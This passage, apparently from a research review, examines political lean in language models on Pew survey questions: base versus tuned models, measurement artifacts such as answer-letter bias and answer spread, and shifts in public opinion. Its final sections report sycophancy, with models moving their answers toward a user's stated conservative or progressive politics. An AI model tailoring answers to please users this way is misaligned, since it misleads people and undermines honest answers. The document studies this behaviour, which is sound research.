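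Researchers could separate these effects by comparing people within each party. Pew releases each respondent's answers with their demographic details and survey weights, so a team that has saved a model's answers could rescore them without querying the model again. It could check whether the model is closer to Democrats with a degree than to Democrats without one, then do the same for Republicans. If the education gap disappeared within both parties, party would be enough to explain it. Splitting the sample by degree would work better than isolating people without a high-school diploma, who are already a small group before the split by party.

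A regression could control for more traits at once. It would predict the distance between the model's answer and each respondent's answer to each question, using the respondent's party, ideology, education, income, religion, age and race. Each question would have its own baseline so that differences in topic do not distort the comparison. The education coefficient would estimate how much closer the model is to graduates than to non-graduates who are alike on the other traits. Because each person answers many questions, the analysis would have to account for the links between their answers. Treating every answer as independent would make the estimates look too precise.

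Education may influence which party people support, and holding party constant removes that part of its effect. Researchers need the adjusted gap to find out why a model's answers resemble those of graduates, but they need the unadjusted gap to find out whether graduates are more likely than other people to get answers they agree with.

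## Does training on human preferences still move models toward liberal opinion?

Tuned models still tend to lean further left than their base versions, but the difference is less clear than it was in 2023. In one recent model family, the base version already leans left. In small-scale experiments, training on example answers changed models' political answers quickly, while training on ratings of which answer is better usually changed them less.

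The studies below test the 2023 contrast between base and tuned models with other material. None of them scores both versions against Democrats and Republicans on the Pew questions. Nearly all their comparisons of the two use open models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish base versions of their leading chat models.

### Studies that find a shift to the left

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared base and tuned versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral, all from 2023, on 89 statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test. They varied the wording and instructions in 30 ways, mostly let the models answer freely, and trained a classifier to label each answer as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the base models scored around zero, and the tuned versions scored further left in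 all three families. The most left-leaning models scored about −0.5. GPT-4, which is also tuned, scored close to the centre.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) compared the two versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B before the 2024 presidential election. They asked the models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics and scored the tone of the answers with a dictionary of positive and negative words. The table shows how much more positive the answers about Biden were than those about Trump.

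| Question about each candidate's policies | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| What are the policies? | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| What are their positive effects? | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| What are their negative effects? | 0.012 | 0.117 |

Tuning widened the difference on all three questions, but the base models already described Biden's policies more warmly. Tone is also an indirect measure of opinion, because an accurate summary of a policy on crime or deportation will contain harsher words than one on childcare.

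Potter and colleagues also had each model choose between Biden and Trump 100 times. All three tuned models and base Qwen chose Biden every time, while base Llama chose him 85 times and base Mixtral 47 times. All 15 of base Llama's votes for Trump came when Trump's name was listed first, so they may reflect name order more than political content.

More recent evidence comes from OLMo 3, a 2025 model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released its training data and intermediate versions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, gave the 7-billion-parameter model 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires at four points in its training. They worded each statement 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each wording. On eight policy areas, the base model leaned in the same direction as the tuned versions,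 mostly to the left, although two of its positions were too weak to distinguish from zero. Tuning mostly strengthened the base model's positions. In this family, the lean seems to begin before anyone trains the model on example answers or ratings.

### How a base model can look neutral

A score of zero from Faulborn and colleagues can mean several things. Their formula takes the share of answers that agree with a set of statements minus the share that disagree, calculates this separately for left-wing and right-wing statements, and then compares the two:

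score = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) ÷ 2

A model that answers every statement neutrally scores 0. A model that agrees with every statement also scores 0, because (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0, and a model that answers at random scores 0 on average. Base models often agree with everything or answer at random, and they may continue a survey question by writing another one instead of answering it.

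The base models' scores in this study were unstable. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "Please respond to the provided statement." Faulborn and colleagues also discarded many low-quality answers from base models, so each score was based on fewer answers. When results vary this much, an average near zero is weak evidence that a base model is politically neutral.

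One remedy is to show the model some answered questions first, so that it picks up the format. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) gave models 60 questions from a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with one politician's answers filled in, then had them predict that politician's answer to another question. It repeated this for 192 members of parliament and seven target questions, and compared the average prediction with the real share of "yes" answers. Without the 60 examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next words. An early OLMo base model answered "no" every time even with the examples.

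In this setup, tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions, and only GPT-3.5 showed a general liberal lean. Some individual answers changed a lot. On whether a child does best with a parent at home full-time, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement by 21 percentage points, and the tuned version underestimated it by about 27. Tuning moved Llama 3.1 8B in the same direction on that question. But it also increased the 8B model's overestimate of how many politicians agreed that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures, from 12.3 points to 31.5.

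These results show that base and tuned models can look more alike when both give usable answers, but they don't rule out a shift in default answers. A model given sixty answers from a conservative politician has a lot of information about whose view to predict, so it might not show the lean it would show without them.

### More neutral answers and more refusals

Tuning also makes models more likely to take no side. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, which tests models on politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral answers to multiple-choice questions rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B. The paper suggests that developers' efforts to make models neutral may be responsible.

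This result is compatible with a shift to the left. Suppose a base model gives liberal and conservative answers equally often and is never neutral. After tuning, 20% of its answers are neutral, 60% liberal and 20% conservative. The model has become both more neutral and more liberal. The paper doesn't report whether the base models favoured Democrats' or Republicans' posts, so it can't show whether tuning moved them to the left.

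Free-text answers also seem to become more neutral after tuning. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that on disputed yes-or-no questions, the base version of Llama 2 mostly took one side, while the chat version mostly presented both. A model that gives balanced answers may still have internal political associations. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), artificially pushing a model in a partisan direction shifted an internal partisan score by the same amount before and after tuning, but only the base model's text became partisan.

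*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and alignment-tuned versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families. Each model was given a persona, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and asked to complete a sentence with that person's opinion. The base models refused about 2% of the time, and the tuned models up to ten times as often. Given the same prompt, about 40% of the tuned models' answers contained moral commentary, compared with about 1% of the base models'. A third of the prompts asked for dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative about the group in question. Only 9% of the tuned models' answers were negative, even with instructions not to editorialise.

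In another test, Lyman and colleagues gave the models personas matching 1,322 survey respondents and asked for four words describing each party's supporters. They dropped one of the six pairs of base and tuned models because both versions mostly failed to complete the task. Both the real respondents and the base models used negative or extreme terms more often for Republicans than for Democrats, and tuning greatly reduced this difference.

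That looks like the opposite of what Potter and colleagues found about Biden and Trump, but the tasks differ because Lyman and colleagues tested steered answers. A general reluctance to be negative could also shrink the party difference without changing the model's political lean. If a base model is negative about Republicans in 60% of its answers and about Democrats in 40%, halving both figures cuts the difference from 20 points to 10 but leaves their ratio unchanged.

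### Example answers or human ratings?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned base models and tested them repeatedly during tuning to find out which part of the process changes political answers. They used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At each test, each model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral toward the topic.

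Tuning began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues tried two public datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot) and Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). With WildChat, the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

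The same base model ended up with different positions on immigration depending on whether it was trained on WildChat or Alpaca, although neither collection has a political purpose. The difference matches the training examples related to the test questions, where 72% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. They used two public sets of pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms. PPO trains a separate reward model to score answers and then tunes the chat model to score well, while DPO and SimPO train the chat model directly on the pairs. The table gives the percentage-point changes after training on UltraFeedback.

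| Topic | Answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | supportive | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Abortion | neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | supportive | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration | neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | supportive | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate change | neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |

In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, the human-rating stage probably has less influence than the example answers, but it does have an effect. They conclude that it changes a model's values very little, which is hard to reconcile with some of these numbers. Supportive answers on climate change rose by 27 points, more than the 15-point change on immigration that they treat as important when Alpaca produced it.

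They attribute the smaller effect to the preference pairs, in which the better and worse answers usually take the same political position and differ mainly in length, tone or style. To test this, they created pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the share of Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration that were supportive by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty led to larger changes. Preference training can therefore change a model's political answers substantially if the answers in each pair take different political positions and the algorithm doesn't restrict change too tightly.

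The 2023 results are consistent with example answers playing a large role, since text-davinci-002 already matched liberals' opinions most closely without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The partisan gap was larger for text-davinci-003, which was trained with that method, but the two models may differ in other ways. Bhatia and colleagues' results don't settle the comparison either, because they measured support for each topic rather than left-right position, and their models are much smaller than commercial ones.

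### Narrower answers

The 2023 study also found that tuning concentrated a model's answers on fewer options, and the evidence that this continued in later models is stronger than the evidence for a liberal shift. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compared base and tuned models with people's answers to international survey questions. It used the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how different two distributions are, with 0 meaning identical. These are the distances from respondents in the United States:

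| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.38 | 0.41 (Alpaca), 0.52 (Tulu) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

All the tuned versions were further from public opinion than their base models, and their answers were less spread out. The comparison for GPT-3 is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't said whether the base model tested is the one behind the tuned version. Distance alone doesn't show which political direction a model moved, since a model that always chose the conservative option would also be far from public opinion.

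*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning can help or hurt a model's predictions of people's answers, depending on how much those people disagree. It compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models, scoring a perfect prediction 100 and one no better than spreading the probability evenly 0. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but lowered them where opinion was most divided. The gains and losses balanced at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. With two options, that is a split of roughly 76% to 24%, and many partisan questions are more evenly divided.

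Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning improved predictions by 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and that narrower answers worsened them by 1.7 points. But they read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the option letters and had the tuned models write out percentages, so some of the difference may come from the change in method. Kambhatla and colleagues compared models' forecasts with the answers they chose and found that written percentages can also hide how narrow a model's own answers are.

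Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the way preference training works. Predicting text rewards a model for reproducing the variety in its training data, whereas preference training rewards it for finding the answer that people like best. With a penalty like PPO's, the ideal tuned model follows this rule:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a base model gives a liberal answer 55% of the time and a conservative one 45%, and the liberal answer earns a slightly higher reward. The liberal share rises to 77% if the difference in reward equals β, and to 96% if it equals 3β. A modest preference in the ratings can therefore make an almost evenly split model give the liberal answer nearly every time, and its survey answers would be both less varied and more liberal.

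Narrowing the range of a model's answers can also, by itself, exaggerate an existing lean. Llama 3's increase from 85 votes for Biden to 100 could result from less variation alone, since the model already favoured him. Mixtral's increase from 47 to 100 is harder to explain this way, because its base version had no clear favourite.

### Possible causes

The 2023 study made the raters' own politics a well-known explanation, but none of these comparisons measured them. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in most pairs in the public datasets take the same political position, which gives raters few chances to reward one side. Companies' private data could contain many more pairs with opposing political positions.

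Experiments give stronger evidence that example answers shift a model's political positions than that preference training does. Bhatia and colleagues changed a model's positions by changing the examples, and Graham and colleagues removed most of GPT-4.1's partisan gap with 200 right-leaning answers about economics. The data used to train OLMo 3 are consistent with this. Ceron and colleagues counted 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its example answers, 4.5 in its preference data and 1.8 in its main pre-training data. However, political documents made up only about 2.6% of the example answers. The positions in the data also correlated strongly with the model's positions before tuning (0.92) and after training on the example answers (0.96). Since all the datasets leaned in the same directions, these correlations can't show which of them caused the model's lean.

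Developers' guidelines may shape both the example answers and the ratings, so outsiders can't easily isolate the guidelines' effect. The guidelines plausibly explain the increase in neutral answers and refusals, since an instruction to avoid taking sides would produce both. They could also create a political lean on particular topics, for example if a rule against demeaning a group makes some conservative answers less acceptable.

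General training for helpfulness could have an unintended political effect. It teaches a model to answer the question, which can reveal a lean from the pre-training data, and OLMo 3 fits this explanation well. It may also make a model more agreeable, and on topics such as climate action, agreeing often means giving the liberal answer. But agreeableness can't explain the shift Faulborn and colleagues found, because their score cancels out a tendency to agree with both sides.

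## Could the result come from the question format or from old survey data?

Question format probably explains much of what the 2023 study found about base models, and it may explain part of the old finding on income. It doesn't easily explain why newer chat models are closer to Democrats than to Republicans, although it could change the size of the gap. The age of the survey data affects how well a model seems to match the whole public more than it affects which party the model is closer to.

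### Answers that follow the letters

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner raise the main objection to the method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, and measured the probability each model gave each option letter, as the 2023 Pew comparison did. The questions cover facts about a person, such as sex, health insurance and income.

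Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each base model, however, spread its probability about as evenly on one question as on the other, which suggested that something other than the questions' content was driving the answers.

To test whether the question format affected the answers, the researchers showed each question with its options in many different orders, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. A model that responds only to content would choose "A" no more often than any other letter, on average. All the models had a substantial bias involving "A", and it was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters. It was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. The letter itself was partly responsible. When the researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", small models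 favoured "I", which often begins an English sentence, as "A" does. With less suggestive labels, such as R, S and N, the position of an option mattered more.

Averaging a model's answers over the different orders cancels these habits. For base models, the averaged answers were close to an even spread on every question. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they weren't consistently closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

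An even spread is a reasonable response to a question about the sex of an unspecified person, so the census questions are weak evidence about opinions. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran the Pew questions from OpinionQA, and every model they tested gave answers closer to an even spread than to any demographic group's answers.

### How random answers produce a closest group

A model that answers at random still gets a representativeness score, and the score differs between groups. In the earlier invented example, Democrats split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across four ordered options, and Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. These are the scores for a model that answers at random and for models that always pick the same option:

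| Model's answers | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| Always option 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | +0.42 |
| Always option 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Always option 3 | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.18 |
| Always option 4 | 0.25 | 0.67 | −0.42 |

The random model looks slightly Republican because Republicans' answers in this example are more evenly spread. It scores better with Republicans than any fixed answer does. On a question with ordered options, random answering also can't score below 0.5, while a fixed answer can score 0. This probably helps explain why the base models in the 2023 study matched the public better than most of the tuned ones.

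In the Pew data, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics have the most evenly spread answers among the income, ideology and religion groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found in 2023 that base models were closest to these same groups. People over 65 and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers in their age and marital status categories, and the 2023 study listed both among the groups that models represented poorly. Near-random answering therefore explains the base models' results well, even if the models had not absorbed the opinions of poorer or more moderate Americans.

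Random answering can't explain the better-known result, that tuned models look close to liberals and people with high incomes. It would make them look close to moderates and people with low incomes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the models' habit of favoring certain answer letters or positions could have produced this shift, which is possible if liberals choose the first option more often than other people do. However, when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options, text-davinci-003's partisan gap grew slightly instead of disappearing.

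### Does the objection apply to current chat models?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't run the Pew questions on any OpenAI model because of the cost, so their Pew test leaves out the two models on which the liberal, high-income finding mainly rests. Among the models they did test, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models were exceptions, because their scores before shuffling did not follow how evenly each group's answers were spread. These three were trained with the most computing power, so the objection may weaken as models improve, although three exceptions are limited evidence.

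Current chat models mostly don't answer at random. The six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested usually repeated the same letter, and turning off the randomness in their answers hardly changed the results.

A model could still keep choosing the same letter because of its position in the list of options. Pew guards against a similar problem in people by reversing the order of the options for some respondents, as it did for many questions in its November 2025 survey. Neither Törnberg and Schimmel nor Graham and colleagues describe doing this for models.

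Still, the order of the answer options is unlikely to have produced the whole lean. Törnberg and Schimmel got far more Republican answers to the same questions and options when the user identified as a conservative Republican. Graham and colleagues also moved GPT-4.1's partisan gap in both directions by fine-tuning it. A fixed preference for certain answer letters would have kept the answers the same in both cases.

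Order could still add to the lean or hide some of it. In the 2023 study, shuffling changed tuned models' partisan gaps by as much as 0.030. An error that large would put GPT-4.1's true gap at +0.017 or +0.077, rather than the measured +0.047. The lean would keep the same direction, but its size is much less certain than a figure with three decimal places implies.

More recent models seem less sensitive to the order of the answer options, at least on another task. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had eight models write percentages for each answer to World Values Survey questions, then compared these with people's answers in 66 countries. When they shuffled the options, the country scores correlated almost perfectly with the original ones, from 0.966 for Aya 23 to 0.997 for GPT-5, so the ranking of countries was stable. But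 a correlation would miss a change that raised or lowered every country's score equally. It could also stay high despite shifts as large as a partisan gap of 0.05, because the differences between countries are much larger than that.

### The opposite problem: models that give only one answer

Current chat models are more likely to vary their answers too little than too much. When they do, the metric is biased in the opposite direction, towards groups whose members agree with each other.

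Suppose a question has two options, and 60% of poorer people and 80% of richer people choose the first. A model that always chooses the first option scores 0.60 with poorer people and 0.80 with richer people. A model that chooses at random scores 0.90 with poorer people and 0.70 with richer people. The closest group therefore changes from richer to poorer people between the two models, even though most people in both groups prefer the first option and the second model has no preference.

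How evenly a model's answers are spread could explain part of the 2023 finding on income. The four base models scored higher with the bottom income bracket, as near-random answers would, while text-davinci-003, whose answers were concentrated, scored higher with the top bracket. People with low incomes give the most evenly spread answers, so concentrating a model's answers would tend to shift its scores in favor of the top bracket, whatever opinions it expressed. The age results also fit this explanation, because people over 65 give the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and their disadvantage almost vanished for text-davinci-003.

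The partisan result seems less vulnerable to this problem. The same base models had partisan gaps close to zero, so nearly random answers appear to be about equally far from both parties' answers. This suggests Democrats' and Republicans' answers are about equally spread out on average, which makes narrow answers less likely to create a partisan gap. The evidence is indirect because the base models also favored certain answer letters, but it gives some reason to trust the partisan result more than the income result.

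Reporting the share of questions on which a model is closer to each party, as is usual, has the same weakness as the scores because it relies on the same distance. Comparing the model's choice with each group's most common answer would remove the effect of spread, but it would also treat a group that splits 51% to 49% the same as one that is nearly unanimous.

### Letter probabilities, written choices and percentages

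Researchers can get a survey answer from a model in several ways, and the choice affects how stable the answers are and how closely they match people's. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods on ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They gave the models profiles of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's answers to questions about voting in the United States and Germany, and to seven Pew questions from 2021 about social and cultural change. They generated 32 million simulated answers.

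The team presented the options with and without letters, in the original order and in reverse, and measured how much the answers agreed across these four versions. The table gives the agreement as Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The last column compares each method with the first method, using the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers to the Pew questions and those of demographic groups. A negative number means a closer match than the first method's.

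| How the model answered | Agreement, 7–8B models | Agreement, 32–70B models | Change in distance, Pew questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 | – |
| Wrote one option | 0.49 | 0.74 | +0.012 |
| Wrote out its reasoning, then one option | 0.48 | 0.69 | −0.010 |
| Wrote a percentage for each option | 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.016 |
| Answered freely, then classified its own answer | 0.54 | 0.76 | −0.001 |

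First-token probabilities, which the 2023 study used, were the least stable in the larger models. Having the model write one option was much more stable, but of the five methods it matched the groups worst, probably in part because single choices lose some of the variety in people's answers. Having the model write percentages gave the best match. Reasoning didn't help consistently, and it sometimes made the match worse for the two Qwen 3 models that can produce long reasoning before they answer.

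These are steered answers, and Ahnert and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to studies of a model's own leanings. If the pattern carries over, the answer letters that models wrote in Törnberg and Schimmel's study are a more stable basis than the first-letter probabilities that Graham and colleagues used for GPT-4.1. Models were closer to Democrats under both methods, so the direction of the lean does not depend on which one is used. Having models write percentages would solve the problem of narrow answers, but those percentages are forecasts of other people's answers.

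A better format doesn't guarantee a good match either. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-sol on eight questions with opposing positions, using 640 personas, mainly to simulate people in Korea. On average, the share choosing a given side was off by 29 to 32 percentage points in every format except one, which had each persona rate the two positions separately and was off by 36 points. In a comparison with Pew's data on Americans, GPT-6-sol was off by 33 points and the older GPT-4.1-mini by 28.

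Wording matters as well as format. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions based on Pew's. Some pairs used kinds of changes known to sway people, such as asking whether something should be "forbidden" rather than "not allowed". Others added typos, which people mostly ignore.

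None of the nine models consistently reacted as people do, and typos changed the answers of every model. The Llama 2 versions tuned on human feedback generally reacted less than their base versions to the changes that sway people. But they reacted more to typos in 23 of the 29 comparisons where both versions changed significantly. The experiment is too old to show how current models behave, but it is a reason not to treat one wording of a question as a neutral test.

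### How much has public opinion changed?

Both reruns compared recent models with people who answered between 2017 and 2021. Pew has since repeated some of its questions and published the results in *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026), its latest study of political groups.

| Answer | Summer 2021 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman | 56% | 67% |
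| Racism is a very big problem | 45% | 35% |
| Climate change is a very big problem | 47% | 36% |
| Violent crime is a very big problem | 61% | 44% |
| Would rather have a bigger government with more services | 50% | 53% |
| The US should admit more legal immigrants | 28% | 29% |

The public moved toward the answers that conservatives more often give on gender, racism and climate change, but barely moved on legal immigration and the size of government. Old survey data could therefore make a liberal model look more representative of today's public than it is, though only on some topics.

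The gender question shows how large the effect can be. A model that always answers that someone can be a man or a woman even if that differs from their sex at birth would score 0.42 with the public of 2021 and 0.32 with the public of 2025. Its partisan gap might not change, however. On a question with two options, this gap is the share of Democrats who choose the model's answer minus the share of Republicans who do, so it would stay the same if both shares fell by ten points. It would change only if the parties moved closer together or further apart, which can happen when people change their minds or switch parties.

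Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models match newer opinion better, using 75 questions that appeared in three successive rounds of the World Values Survey, the earliest from the late 2000s. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest round best. But the researchers looked only at selected countries that the models already matched fairly well, and they used written percentages instead of the models' own answers. The latest round ran from 2017 to 2022, about the same years as the surveys in OpinionQA. So the result suggests that models reflect recent opinion better than opinion from the 2000s, but it doesn't show whether they match Americans in 2025 better than Americans in 2021.

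People with the same party label also disagree a lot. Kiley and colleagues used cluster analysis to sort 10,357 adults into nine groups with similar answers to 30 questions about values, ignoring party. About 15% of Republicans and people who lean Republican were in groups left of centre, and a similar share of Democrats were in groups right of centre. Five groups with mixed values make up 62% of the public.

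The largest group, the Order and Opportunity Left, makes up 18% of adults. Of its members, 65% are Democrats or lean Democratic, and 25% are Republicans or lean Republican. They are liberal on economics but worry more about crime than other mostly Democratic groups do, and a wide majority consider secure borders very or extremely important. Only 20% of Leftward Progressives, the youngest group and one of the most liberal, say the same about borders. A model could be closer to Democrats than to Republicans by resembling either group, and a single score for Democrats can't show which.

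## Do the answers depend on who seems to be asking?

The answers do depend on who seems to be asking, and the effect can be larger than the models' default lean. Chat models give much more conservative answers to the same Pew questions when the user claims to be a conservative Republican. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear sycophancy. It is less clear whether sycophancy also explains the answers models give when users don't say who they are.

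### One added sentence

In the second phase of their experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans and put them to the same six models again. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same.

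| Who was asking | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody described | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of each model's default |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker seemed conservative, all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 changed the most, and were closer to Democrats on only 14–15% of questions. Five of the six models also moved from left to right of centre on the Political Compass Test. GPT-4o moved right, from −1.12 to −0.50, but stayed left of centre.

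The shift to the right was stable across runs. The conservative sentence increased the models' average distance from Democrats by 0.148 in the first run, 0.150 averaged over four runs, and 0.148 with randomness turned off.

### Is the effect eight times larger in one direction?

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the conservative sentence brought the models' answers 0.081 closer to Republicans', about eight times the 0.010 shift toward Democrats' answers that the progressive sentence produced. All six models shifted more for the conservative asker than for the progressive one.

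The eightfold ratio is fragile, however, because its denominator is close to zero. Over four runs, the progressive sentence changed the average distance from Democrats by 0.000, which would make the ratio meaningless. Measured by the share of questions, the models moved 28–62 points to the right and 10–17 points to the left, a ratio of about three to one.

A model's answers can also move left without changing its distance from Democrats. In the earlier invented example with four options, switching from option 2 to option 1 lowers a model's score for Republicans from 0.60 to 0.33 but leaves its score for Democrats at 0.75.

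The models also had less room to move left. They were already closer to Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions, so only about a quarter could switch. Based on the midpoints of the published ranges, the progressive sentence switched about half of the questions that could move left, and the conservative sentence switched about 60% of those that could move right. By this measure, the models' starting positions could explain most of the imbalance.

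### Do models assume that a left-leaning researcher is asking?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models answer a bare survey question as if the asker were a researcher who would like a liberal answer, and that part of the models' default lean comes from accommodating that person. On this reading, a progressive asker changes the answers little because the models were already answering as if to someone similar.

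"Whose opinions do newer chat models reflect?" describes a test that asked models which option "the person asking this question wants to hear" on the 30 most partisan questions. With no asker described, the models named the option most distinctive of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most distinctive of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time when the asker was described as progressive and 19% of the time when the asker was described as conservative. In another test, the models described the likely asker in their own words, and 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst.

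These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. A model might name the Democratic option because it treats that option as correct and predicts that anyone asking wants the correct answer. The models' descriptions of the asker also don't suggest a left-leaning researcher, since the default asker averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), near the midpoint.

A better test is to replace the supposed researcher with someone else. Törnberg and Schimmel did this on the same 30 questions, using three askers with no stated politics:

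| Who was asking | Average distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody described | 0.255 |
| A student doing civics homework | 0.248 |
| A retiree filling in a mailed survey | 0.288 |
| An ordinary American answering a survey | 0.290 |
| A progressive Democrat | 0.188 |
| A conservative Republican | 0.724 |

The lean barely changed when a retiree was asking. GPT-5 accounts for most of the small shift, and the other five models moved by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. If the lean came mainly from accommodating an imagined liberal academic, it should have shrunk a lot. Such accommodation therefore probably explains little of the default lean, unless models also respond to retirees as if they wanted liberal answers. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the lean would disappear with a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could define one.

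### Do models answer in character?

The added sentence might also work as an instruction to play a role. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is close to the wording people use for such requests, so a model might give a conservative Republican's answers. In that case the experiment would measure steered answers and provide little evidence about how models treat conservative users.

The answers to two of Törnberg and Schimmel's other askers are harder to explain this way. One asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the other at the progressive Center for American Progress. Neither told the model to adopt a view, but the answers to both showed a smaller version of the same pattern.

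A Brazilian study separated the user from the model even more clearly. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) told 21 models in the system prompt that they were talking to a user who identified with the left or the right. The models then rated their agreement with 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. Every model moved toward the user's side, and most went from leaning left to leaning right when the user was right-wing. This is good evidence that models adapt to users without being told to play a role, although mentioning a user's politics in the system prompt may imply that the answers should suit that user.

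Most of the 21 models also moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. Soares and colleagues caution that their right-wing statements may have been harder to agree with at first. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further for left-wing users, but in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment it had moved further for the conservative. The imbalance therefore seems to depend partly on the questions, not just on the model.

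Törnberg and Schimmel's main evidence against the role-playing explanation is a correlation of +0.80 between how far left a model leaned by default and how far right it moved for the conservative asker. They argue that a model following an instruction should resist more the further left it leans. But role-playing could produce the same correlation. If all six models could imitate a Republican equally well, they would end up in about the same place, so those that started furthest left would move the most. A ceiling would also produce the correlation, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge.

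Six models are also too few for the correlation to be strong evidence. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 across six cases runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, and two of the models come from the same company.

The evidence suggests that models adapt to users' politics, and that role-playing probably adds to the effect when the wording encourages it. Törnberg and Schimmel also think some instruction-following is almost certainly involved.

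### Who the user is and what the user thinks

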